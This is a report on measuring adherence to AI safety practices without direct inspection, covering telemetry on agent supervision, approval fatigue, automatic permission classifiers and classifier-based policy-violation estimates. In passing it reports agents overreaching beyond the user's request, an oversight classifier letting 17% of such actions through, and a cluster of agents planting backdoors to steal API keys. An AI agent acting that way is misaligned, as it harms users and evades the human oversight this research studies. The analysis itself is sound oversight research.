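# Measuring adherence to AI safety practices without direct inspection

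## What adherence means and what makes a measurement indirect

AI developers and users are expected to follow a growing number of practices meant to reduce harm. Developers promise to test their models for dangerous capabilities, monitor for misuse and label what their systems generate. Users should supervise AI agents (AI systems that use tools to take actions, such as running code or sending messages), follow the provider's usage policy and say when they have used AI. A safety practice is any such measure that a law, contract, public commitment or professional norm requires of a developer or user. Adherence is the extent to which they carry out the practice, regardless of what they have promised or documented.

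The obvious way to check adherence is direct inspection, in which someone examines the internal records, systems, staff or sites with access from the inspected party. Outsiders seldom get that access, so most of what they know about adherence comes from proxies, which are observable quantities that stand in for it.

### From norm to number

Suppose a company tells its engineers to review what a coding agent does. Before the agent runs a command or opens a file, it asks for permission, and the engineer clicks "approve" or "reject". Anyone outside the team who wants to know whether the engineers follow the rule has only a count of clicks on "approve".

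The case contains four separate things. The norm is to review the agent's actions. The behaviour it calls for is that an engineer reads the command, works out what it would do and decides whether to allow it. That behaviour leaves a trace, here a log line recording which button was pressed and when. Somebody then computes a number from the traces, perhaps the share of requests approved. People who quote the number usually want to describe the behaviour.

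Social scientists have worked with a similar chain for decades. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to the evaluation of AI systems. Its four levels are a loose background concept, an explicit definition that ties the concept to observable things, the measuring instruments, and the resulting measurements. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) traces measurement failures to mismatches between such levels. With the click count, a mismatch can occur between any two adjacent levels.

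It can be hard for outsiders to establish even that a norm exists. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, relaying the Financial Times, reported that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon now needed a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted code changes. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements. Even an undisputed rule may be vague. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Whether these developers follow a rule to "review the agent's work" depends on whether the rule covers only the code or also the commands the agent runs while producing it.

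*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes an experiment that bears on the link between behaviour and the trace it leaves. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous ever ran. Of the testers, 143 refused the command and 910 approved it. Some of the 910 presumably never read it. Others may have read it and missed the danger, which means they followed the norm but did it badly. A click log records both kinds of approval in the same way as a careful one.

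A vendor published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with an automatic check, and the testers were not risking their own code. Still, the programmer Simon Willison, who is outside the company, found it easy to believe that people who must click "OK" every few steps stop being much of a safeguard.

The trace can also disappear. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans have run by default in automatic mode, where a classifier vets each of the agent's requests to use a tool. A researcher counting approval clicks through that month could have seen them drop even if no one's diligence had changed.

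The last stage is turning the trace into a number, which depends heavily on the choice of denominator. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) gives two formulas for human intervention. One averages over runs, (1/N) Σ hᵢ, where hᵢ can be 1 for a run in which a person stepped in and 0 otherwise. The other divides all interventions by all the steps the agents took, Σ Hᵢ / Σ Tᵢ. If ten runs of a hundred steps each have one intervention, the intervention rate is 100% by the first formula and 1% by the second.

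Definitions can change a result just as much. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) studied safety frameworks, the policies in which developers set out which capabilities they consider dangerous, how they test for them and what safeguards follow. Zhu measured the share of material changes to a framework that the developer's own account of the revision leaves out. That share is 64% if a vague mention counts as silence and 30% if it counts as disclosure. Zhu reports both figures, so readers can see how much the result depends on that choice.

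*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) contrasts height, which anyone with a ruler can measure, with socioeconomic status, which nobody can observe and which researchers infer from income, education or occupation. Adherence falls between the two. Somebody standing behind the engineer could see whether she scrolled through the command, but whether four seconds of scrolling amounts to a review depends on what the norm means. Direct inspection can therefore show what people did, but the norm still has to be defined before anyone can judge whether they adhered to it.

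### Why outsiders seldom look inside

Secrecy is the most familiar obstacle to direct inspection, and part of it is legitimate. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, accept that developers of the most capable ("frontier") systems have to keep many safety and security details confidential. They report that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. When a developer does give assessors non-public access, it typically does so under a custom contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and it can influence the timing, scope and publication of the result.

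Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, add that developers worry about on-site evaluators accidentally seeing intellectual property or finding improprieties with legal consequences, and about the staff time the work takes on both sides. The first assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems with employee-like access took place only in March 2026, and one person carried it out over three weeks.

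Scale and privacy can force even the company that holds the data to measure indirectly. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). A human reader would need nearly 2,800 hours to review them at ten seconds each. Anthropic had its own model classify the calls instead, and privacy constraints kept its staff from checking the underlying data by hand.

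Charnock and colleagues point out that United States statutes authorize inspectors to work on site at nuclear plants, banks and meat producers. The comparable duties on AI developers mostly concern documents. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to justify any material modification within thirty days, and signatories of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send each update to the EU's AI Office. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large frontier developers to hire a third party every year for an independent audit of compliance.

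### Who measures whom

The parties being measured are model developers, businesses that build products on those models, and end users. One party often holds the evidence about another. Anthropic can follow a whole Claude Code session because Claude Code is its own product, but it receives requests from a business customer's agent as isolated tool calls, which it has no reliable way to join into sessions. An agent that looks unsupervised in those calls may have a human reviewer further downstream. Anthropic's classifier also made the opposite error, sometimes finding human involvement where there was none, so the company treats its estimates of involvement as an upper bound. That bound can only apply to involvement visible in the calls, and any later review in the customer's own system would be additional.

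Four kinds of measurer are often involved. The provider sees the most but has a stake in the result. A regulator can demand only the information that the statute allows. Researchers use surveys, public documents and public code repositories. Some third parties keep their own logs. For example, a website operator records every visit by an AI developer's crawler (a program that collects pages automatically) and can count these visits without anyone's permission.

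| Safety practice | Typical proxy | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising agents | Approvals, interruptions and session lengths in telemetry, the usage records a product creates automatically | The agent's provider; for public code, the hosting platform |
| Obeying usage policies | Share of conversations that a classifier flags | The model's provider |
| Disclosing AI use | Answers to surveys; statistical signs of AI in texts without a disclosure | Researchers, publishers, employers |
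| Labelling AI output | Share of test outputs that carry a label or watermark | Anyone who can use the service |
| Respecting crawler rules | Requests for pages that a site has closed to crawlers | Website operators, network companies |
| Publishing and keeping a safety framework | Contents of the published versions and the changes between them | Anyone, as long as old versions survive |
| Reporting incidents | Reports on file, set against incidents known from other sources | Regulators, public incident databases |

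### Five terms for what can go wrong

Validity is the degree to which a proxy measures the adherence people take it to measure. If most engineers click "approve" without reading, the number of approvals has low validity as a measure of review, even if the count is exact. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) argues that validating a measure requires empirical evidence and that a careful definition is not enough.

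When adherence can't be observed, a proxy can't be compared with it directly, so the evidence that the proxy is valid has to be circumstantial. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) uses a method from the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, which is to work out what the hidden quantity should correlate with and what it should be independent of, then check whether the proxy behaves the same way. If approvals reflected review, engineers should take longer over a risky command than a trivial one, and their chance of stopping a dangerous command shouldn't depend much on how many prompts they have already seen. But in Anthropic's experiment, testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Where several proxies exist, *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) recommends training a model to predict one of them and testing its predictions against the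 others. Wallach and colleagues add that validity in one setting doesn't establish validity in another, so a proxy has to be checked again in each new setting.

Coverage is the part of the relevant population that a data source can capture. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset of reviews of agent-written code in public GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks), so it doesn't cover code review inside a bank, for example. *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) classes coverage errors as errors of representation and separates them from errors in measuring the thing itself. The distinction matters because a platform's complete logs can look like a census while covering only that platform's users. *TED-On* also credits logs with an advantage over surveys, which is that people leave these traces without being asked a researcher's question,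 so the data record what they did rather than what they are willing to report. This advantage may not hold for engineers who know their manager counts their clicks, since they may change what they do.

Prevalence is the true share of cases in which someone violates the practice. If engineers approve 50 of 1,000 commands without reading them, the prevalence of unread approvals is 5%. Sensitivity is the share of violations that a detector flags, so a classifier that flags 90 of 100 forbidden conversations has a sensitivity of 90%. Specificity is the share of compliant cases that the detector does not flag. If the same classifier flags only 2 of 100 compliant conversations, its specificity is 98%.

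Estimating sensitivity and specificity requires cases whose status is already known. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) proposes running an automatic compliance checker on both compliant and non-compliant systems and comparing its output with the known answers. Anthropic's planted command is the same type of test, with the human reviewer as the detector. Reviewers caught the command in 143 of 1,053 tries, a sensitivity of 13.6%. Sensitivity alone is easy to inflate, since a tester who refused every command would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

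### A rate is not an accusation

The same detector can work well for measuring a population and badly for judging one person. If 100 of 10,000 conversations break a usage policy, the classifier just described flags 90 of them. It also flags 2% of the 9,900 conversations that follow the policy, which makes 198. Fewer than a third of the 288 flags are correct, so a provider that suspended every flagged user would mostly punish people who had done nothing wrong.

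The prevalence is still recoverable. The share of flagged conversations equals sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence), and solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (flagged share − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here that is (0.0288 − 0.02) / 0.88, or exactly 1%. The rate can be corrected for false alarms because their expected number is known, although nobody knows which flags are false.

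The estimate depends on accurate error rates, and when violations are rare, a small mistake in those rates can change it substantially. If the classifier's true specificity had been 97.12% instead of 98%, it would have produced 288 flags from 10,000 conversations even if none contained a violation. An error of less than one percentage point in specificity can therefore lead to an estimate that one conversation in a hundred breaks the rules when none does.

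Real reviewers show the same split between group and individual. Yu and colleagues followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed code changes) from AI agents, and compared each person's earlier reviews with their later ones. Across the group, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews, far more than chance would explain. Yet 28% of the reviewers became less approving and another 20% didn't change. The median reviewer contributed only 17 reviews, so in at least one of the two periods a single decision moves that person's rate by more than ten points. The group's trend is therefore very weak evidence that a particular engineer has grown careless. Even for the group, Yu and colleagues can't rule out that approvals rose because the agents' code got better.

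Conversely, a leaked email or a well-documented incident may conclusively show that one company broke one rule on one day, but give no information about how often companies break it.

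## Telemetry on how users supervise AI agents

An AI agent product can automatically record each time a user approves an action or interrupts the agent, and how long the agent works before it stops. This telemetry covers far more sessions than a survey could.

In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of its own telemetry, which outside researchers have since used as a point of comparison.

### What Anthropic could see

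One source is whole Claude Code sessions, which show when the agent started and stopped working and whether the user stopped it. Each stretch of work from start to stop is a "turn". These sessions cover only one product, which people use overwhelmingly for software engineering.

The study's other source is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the public API, which other companies' software uses to access Claude. The calls came from thousands of customers, and slightly more than half were unrelated to software engineering. Each call includes the customer's instructions to the model and the conversation so far. The calls aren't linked into sessions, so researchers can't use them to measure how long an agent ran or how often somebody stopped it.

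In Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve, which lets the agent act without manual approval, about 20% of the time. People with 750 sessions used it over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, then declined somewhat. The median stayed at around 45 seconds.

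Anthropic had Claude judge each API call from its context and found that 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

The 0.8% of calls that were irreversible come to about 8,000 in the sample. The 27% of calls with no apparent human involvement could include all of them or none, because the totals don't show how the two groups overlap.

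Anthropic did look at a related combination, risk and autonomy. Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 on both, and the company averaged the scores within clusters of similar actions. Few clusters scored high on both. One that did, with averages of 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy, consisted of agents planting backdoors to steal API keys (credentials that give software access to a service). The company suspects that many such cases were security tests. Averages can also hide a dangerous call in an otherwise harmless cluster.

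### Lapsed oversight or a different kind of oversight

The increase in auto-approval could mean that people stop supervising once they get comfortable. Anthropic prefers the explanation that experienced users stop approving individual steps and instead watch the agent and intervene when something goes wrong. On that basis, it advises against rules that would require a human to approve every action.

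The main evidence for Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users interrupt more. Users have to be present to interrupt, so at least some of these users are. The interruptions are weaker evidence of what users are checking for. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason, and the most common, at 32%, was to provide missing technical context or corrections. In another 17% the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 14% the user either had enough help already or wanted to take the next step personally. Most interruptions may therefore have little to do with preventing harm.

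The interruption rate could also rise without users becoming more watchful. A user who must approve each step can stop the agent by declining a request. After switching to auto-approve, the same user has to interrupt the agent instead, so the telemetry records an interruption where it would previously have recorded a rejection.

Longer turns also raise the interruption rate per turn. A user who stops the agent on average once per twenty minutes of work, for example, would interrupt about 5% of one-minute turns and nearly 10% of two-minute turns. If experienced users give the agent longer tasks, their rate per turn goes up even when their rate per minute doesn't.

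The two trends could also come from different people. Some experienced users might auto-approve everything and leave, while others approve by hand and interrupt often. Both averages would then rise with experience even though nobody had moved from approving to monitoring. The interruption rate within auto-approved sessions, broken down by user experience, would be more informative.

The figures may also not show individuals changing. For this comparison, Anthropic included only people who had signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been comfortable with auto-approve from the start. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variance in how much autonomy they reported granting, compared with 2.1% for differences between kinds of work.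 Because habits vary this much from person to person, it is risky to predict how new users will come to behave from how heavy users behave now.

Default settings also make the increase in auto-approval harder to interpret. During the study period, Claude Code asked for approval unless the user changed the settings. Some people may have wanted auto-approval from their first day but taken a while to find it. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the increase may reflect users adjusting the product to match preferences they already had.

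The switch to automatic mode as the default in August 2026 reversed this, so a rise in auto-approval after that date is not evidence about trust. Auto-approval has also changed in meaning. Under the older option that disabled all permission prompts, an action could run with no check. In automatic mode, file reads and edits within the project run without review, while a classifier reviews riskier actions such as shell commands. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in total, the agent stops and the human has to decide.

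Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by the company's employees and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the test excludes overreach that nobody noticed, and the classifier may do worse on it.

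The same article reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, the figure people most often cite as evidence of lapsed attention. Anthropic presents it alongside a description of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. If manual approval was already a formality, users who abandon it lose little protection. But a careful reviewer would also accept most requests if most were harmless. Distinguishing careful users from inattentive ones requires knowing how they respond to harmful requests.

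### What people do with harmful requests

Experimenters can test how well users supervise agents by planting harmful requests. In Anthropic's planted-command test, most testers approved the dangerous command. In two smaller experiments, people were more cautious but still approved a large share of the requests they should have refused.

For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. One group of 34 had to approve or deny every action. They approved 94.1% of the necessary actions and 40.3% of the unrequested ones (96 of 238), so they weren't approving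 blindly.

Their approval also varied a lot with the action. Thirty of the 34 allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven allowed a public post saying that the user was travelling. Excluding the call, the group approved 32% of the unrequested actions. Many people may have thought the call was a good idea, so whether an approval counts as a lapse depends partly on whether the norm is to keep the agent to the literal task or to allow only what the user would want.

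For a second group, a model screened the actions first, and participants reviewed only ten of them, including all seven unrequested ones. Seeing fewer prompts did not seem to make people more careful, since this group approved 46.1%, slightly more than the group that saw every action. But the study took participants about eleven minutes, which may be too short for fatigue to set in.

A third group wrote standing rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and accessing private data. Participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about an unrequested action, they approved it in 133 of 199 cases. Yan cautions against comparing this group directly with the others, because its participants saw only the requests that their own rules sent them. Some also joined after random assignment had ended. Still, telemetry can easily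 record that a user has chosen to be asked, and in this group that choice coincided with approving two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so asking them how well they were supervising would not have revealed the problem.

Even attentive users can approve harmful requests, because some look harmless in isolation. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies such requests. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is allowed and the file name is unremarkable, but the agent had copied raw invoice rows into the file several steps earlier.

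Eighty volunteers each judged twelve requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Those who saw a conventional prompt, which gave only a short description of the action, approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. A second group also saw the exact details of the action and approved 43.3%. The approval rate fell to 32.5% when the prompt added the user's original instructions and a log of the earlier steps, and to 24.2% when it organized the same information around the consequence of the action, although the difference between these last two could be due to chance. The extra information took time to read, and the median decision took 38.6 seconds with the full log, compared with 16.3 seconds with the conventional prompt.

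A product's approval figures partly measure the design of its prompts, since the same person might approve a dangerous action in one interface and reject it in another. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files outside the laboratory. In 31 of them, the approval prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a command to run a script but not what the script would do. Another category, with 80 reports, involved actions that users had approved automatically. Because the reports only cover cases where something went wrong, they can't show how often either kind of approval leads to trouble.

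The 93% figure is weak evidence of fatigue, because if unsafe requests are rare, the overall approval rate barely depends on whether users catch them. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved 91.7% of safe requests with the conventional prompt. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of requests in real use are unsafe. Users who approve safe requests at the volunteers' rate will accept 90.8% of all requests if they catch every unsafe one, and 91.8% if they approve every unsafe one. Small differences in how people treat safe requests could easily hide that one-point gap. Anthropic's planted-command test is better evidence, because testers refused a known dangerous command less often as they saw more prompts.

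Active involvement doesn't guarantee good supervision either. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents' code contained a silent defect, which rerunning the provided example might not expose. In 23 of 71 such cases, participants did only generic checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to "check" its solution, which telemetry would record as engagement.

Monitoring may leave few traces. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers described planning the work with the agent, setting up controls before it runs, watching it in real time and reviewing the result. Counts of approvals and interruptions mostly cover what happens while the agent is running, so a developer who restricts the agent's access beforehand and reads every changed line afterwards could look passive in those counts.

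In their survey, Wu and colleagues found no evidence that developers who auto-approve agents' actions make up for it with other safeguards. They compared autonomy in each of eleven development activities with how often developers approved each of seven types of action without close review. In 48 of the 77 combinations, developers who granted more autonomy also approved more often without close review. None of 110 comparisons showed a significant link between autonomy and the use of safeguards. Although 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, only 20% said they logged or audited its actions. These are self-reports from a sample that doesn't represent developers in general, but they count against the idea that people who delegate more are generally careful in other ways.

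Anthropic is probably right that many experienced users are still present and still correct the agent. Neither the telemetry nor the experiments show that these users catch harmful actions more often than people who approve each step. They might, since manual approval is a low bar.

### How far to trust the 73%

The API figures have different problems. One is that the classifier tends to label conversations as having human involvement when there was none. This can happen because a conversation can contain a person's words without that person steering the agent. For example, an agent that moderates a forum reads messages from people who aren't directing it.

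That tendency makes 73% an upper bound on visible human involvement. As an illustration, if 15% of the "human involved" labels were wrong, the true share would be 0.73 × 0.85, or about 62%. The labels on the remaining 27% of calls are more reliable, since Anthropic found in a manual check that "no human" labels were nearly always correct. For anyone worried about missing supervision, "at least about a quarter of calls show no human involvement" is a safer reading of the data than "nearly three quarters have a human in the loop".

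The same classifier found human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. The classifier may also over-report human involvement more on one kind of task than on the other. Claude judged both complexity and involvement from the same text, so errors in the two could be related, and the true gap might be somewhat larger or smaller than 20 points.

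Even with a perfect classifier, Anthropic couldn't tell whether a call was real, such as whether an agent's financial trades were executed or simulated. Its labels also don't separate production use from evaluations, and automated tests may run without a human on purpose. If a tenth of the sampled calls came from such tests, and the labels were otherwise correct, the share of remaining calls with human involvement would be 81% (73/90), up from 73%. Counting reviews that happen later in customers' own systems would raise it further.

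The choice of unit can have a much larger effect than any of these errors. Suppose ten customers supervise their agents and make 10 calls each, while an eleventh doesn't supervise its agent and makes 900. Then 91% of customers supervise their agents, but only 10% of calls come from supervised agents. The customer figure is relevant to a regulator who wants to know how many companies follow a rule on human oversight. The call figure matters more for the amount of unsupervised activity, provided that each call carries a similar risk.

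Anthropic sampled individual calls, so its 73% is a share of calls, not of customers. It notes that this gives extra weight to deployments that make many calls in a row, such as coding agents that edit files repeatedly. If the busiest customers supervise closely, the share of customers who do so is below 73%, and if the busiest agents run unattended, it is higher. Readers can't tell which is true unless Anthropic also publishes the share of customers, or at least shows how concentrated the calls are. Tasks that only a few customers perform are even harder to study, because the company's privacy rules exclude small clusters from its results.

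### Telemetry from other sources

Some independent evidence comes from developers who publish their session logs. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from more than 700 public repositories whose developers had installed a logging tool. Unlike Anthropic's staff, these researchers could read the conversations and check a model's labels against human judgements. However, their sample is limited to early adopters who agreed to make their logs public, and who may behave differently because others can read them.

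Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses telemetry that companies collect on their employees' use of Claude Code, linked to their GitHub activity where available. The table compares these two sources with Anthropic's figures for Claude Code.

| Source | Typical length of agent work | 99.9th percentile | Measure of human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about 45 seconds per turn | over 45 minutes at its peak | user interrupts 5% to 9% of turns, depending on experience |
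| Baumann and colleagues | about 20 seconds per turn | 55 minutes | user interrupts 4.5% of turns |
| Jellyfish Research | 1 minute per session | 94 minutes | user active for at most 30% of the time in 83% of the longest turns |

All three found that most agent work is short and that a small fraction runs for most of an hour or longer. Anthropic's interruption rates are also similar to those of Baumann and colleagues, which is reassuring given how differently they obtained their data.

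The two studies disagree about how often the agent stops to ask a question. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and it treats these pauses as an important form of oversight. Baumann and colleagues found questions in only about 3% of turns, which is less often than users interrupted, and they call the difference from Anthropic's result surprising. The studies cover different users and periods, and may define a question differently. Until someone explains the gap, it would be unwise to rely on the agent's questions as evidence that a human is in control.

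Baumann and colleagues also examined what users wrote after the agent had finished. In about 46% of their prompts, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. Interruption rates don't include any of this, which suggests that they miss most of the feedback users give. Users did so about as often in sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, so people who delegate nearly all the coding don't seem to be passive. This is some of the better evidence for Anthropic's view that supervision changes form.

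Despite this feedback, an automated scanner found 0.47 newly introduced vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in those sessions, compared with 0.12 where humans wrote all the committed code. The two groups may involve different kinds of projects, and the scanner makes mistakes. Still, users can evidently push back often and end up with more security flaws.

The supervision measure from Jellyfish Research is harder to interpret. The share of turns with low human activity rose from 9% among ordinary turns to 83% among the longest 0.1%. Much of that rise may be arithmetic, since a minute of typing takes up half of a two-minute turn but about 1% of a 94-minute one. The measure also doesn't distinguish a user who silently watches the screen from one who has left, or an interruption from a message that adds context. Some long runs weren't really autonomous work. One lasted over three hours because the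 agent was waiting for an automated build to finish.

Cursor, a coding tool that works with models from several developers, has an automatic reviewer that checks some of its agents' actions before they run. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, reports that the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and that the agent interrupts the user at least once in about 7% of chats in this mode. The 7% is similar to Anthropic's 5% to 9% but doesn't corroborate it, because Anthropic's figures are the share of turns in which the human interrupts the agent.

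Cursor has also made its automatic reviewer the default for new users. As with Claude Code, its future telemetry will contain fewer human approvals, and a smaller share of what remains will reflect a choice by the user. Anthropic's follow-up study of how people direct Claude Code covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, but the data end in April 2026, four months before automatic mode became the default.

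## Classified conversations and rates of policy violation

Checking whether people follow a provider's usage policy requires the text of their conversations, because session lengths and approval clicks are little help. A request for a phishing email and one for a birthday card may produce identical telemetry. As with agents' tool calls, scale and privacy rule out reading every conversation by hand, so providers use a model to label the conversations and then count the labels.

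Anthropic has published an unusually full account of its system for this, first called Clio and now Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe in *Clio* how the system works and how they tested it.

### From conversations to clusters

Clio takes a sample of conversations and extracts "facets" from each one, meaning attributes such as its language, its length or what the user wanted. A simple program can count the messages, but for facets that require judgement, a model reads the conversation and answers a fixed question about it. For example, if a user wants a caption for a video about marketing a small business, the model summarizes the request in one sentence and leaves out private details.

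The next step is embedding, which turns each summary into a list of numbers so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. The k-means algorithm then sorts the summaries into a preset number of groups. It places a centre for each group, assigns every summary to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average of its members, repeating the last two steps until the groups stop changing. A large sample can have thousands of groups.

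A model then reads some of the summaries in each group and writes a title and description. The caption request goes into the cluster "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics", and further rounds of grouping place that cluster under a broader heading about digital marketing. Clio drops clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any whose description still contains private information, before analysts see the titles, descriptions and counts. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

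Safety investigations also use Clio, but with fewer restrictions. Clio keeps small clusters, its results can be traced to accounts, and a few authorized employees may read conversations that Anthropic's systems have flagged. In one investigation, Clio found a large cluster of requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on a single topic. No single conversation broke the usage policy, so a classifier that judged conversations one at a time would have passed them all. Anthropic concluded that the accounts were engaged in coordinated abuse and removed them.

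Clustering is good at finding problems nobody had thought to look for, but poor at measuring how common they are. Anthropic warns in its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) that two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and that one topic may be split across several clusters or share one with another topic. Each conversation also goes into only one cluster, although roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover multiple topics. To measure prevalence, Anthropic recommends asking a question with a fixed set of answers about every conversation and counting the answers.

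### What the accuracy tests covered

The best-known figure for Clio's accuracy, 94%, comes from a test on synthetic conversations whose topics the researchers already knew. They wrote 20 broad categories, such as financial planning, and had Claude invent narrower subjects, write prompts on them and continue the conversations. This produced 19,476 transcripts in 15 languages. Clio summarized and clustered the transcripts without seeing the categories, then matched each cluster to the category that fitted best. It put 94% of the transcripts in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

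On a second synthetic set, covering 18 troubling topics such as illegal drug manufacturing, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues think some of the drop occurred because Claude was evasive about such material, both when it wrote the transcripts and when it read them. Some of the categories also overlapped.

Detecting policy violations is harder than either test. Claude wrote each synthetic transcript to be about its topic, whereas a user who wants malware may present the request as homework. The topic also may not show whether a conversation violates policy. Two people can ask the same question about network security, one to protect a company and the other to break into it, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't definitively determine a user's intent.

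Forbidden activities are also rarer in real traffic than the synthetic categories were in the test set. Those categories held nearly a thousand transcripts each on average, or 5% of the set, so a few misclassified conversations barely changed their size. Suppose a forbidden activity makes up 0.1% of real traffic and Clio wrongly puts 0.3% of all other conversations in the same category. The category will look four times as large as it is, even though Clio has sorted more than 99% of conversations correctly.

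The researchers also tested Clio on real conversations. People reviewed 200 of them and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The reviewers rated how concerning each conversation was on a scale from 1 to 5, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with Claude's, which means they and Claude put the conversations in a similar order. The correlation doesn't establish how many violations Claude would catch at a given cut-off, because a model that scored every conversation a point too high could still have a perfect rank correlation. Anthropic's safety tools had already flagged half of the 200 conversations, so we can learn little from that half about the conversations those tools miss.

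Tamkin and colleagues looked for missed violations by comparing Claude's concern scores with the flags from Anthropic's separate safety classifiers. The classifiers had flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster about writing extremely sexual and violent fiction, and 31% in a cluster of unconstrained roleplay with sensitive themes. They also often missed translations of sexually explicit text. These percentages aren't exact sensitivities, because some conversations in the clusters may have been within the rules and the researchers treated Claude's scores as the truth. But they suggest that sensitivity varies a great deal between kinds of violation, so an average over all kinds would depend on which were common that month.

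The same comparison showed that the classifiers often wrongly flagged discussions of the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures and requests for help with a résumé, perhaps because résumés are full of personal information.

Anthropic clarified in its 2026 guidance that the published accuracy figures, including the 94%, apply to questions about topic. The original work did not validate questions about the model's behaviour or the user's emotions. Anthropic also warns that Clio's prompts slightly favour cluster descriptions that name a harm, so Clio can label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". And if a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one. Anthropic advises against using such clusters to make strong claims about how common a harm is.

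### From flag rate to prevalence

Suppose a provider does use a proper yes-or-no classifier, and it flags 1.2% of conversations. The correction for the classifier's errors, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator and dating from 1978, then gives

prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, a flag rate of 1.2% implies a prevalence of 0.002 / 0.79, or 0.25%. If the specificity is 99.5% instead, the prevalence is 0.007 / 0.795, or 0.88%. The estimate more than triples when the share of non-violating conversations that the classifier wrongly flags falls from 1% to 0.5%.

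The table shows the implied prevalence for other combinations, always with a flag rate of 1.2%.

| Specificity | Sensitivity 60% | Sensitivity 80% | Sensitivity 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 99.0% | 0.34% | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 99.5% | 1.18% | 0.88% | 0.78% |
| 99.9% | 1.84% | 1.38% | 1.22% |

Errors in specificity affect the estimated violation rate more than errors in sensitivity. A fall in sensitivity from 80% to 60% raises the estimate by about a third, whereas small changes in specificity can move it from zero to more than 1%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026), which deals with online platforms, therefore recommends putting most of the checking effort into confirmed non-violations.

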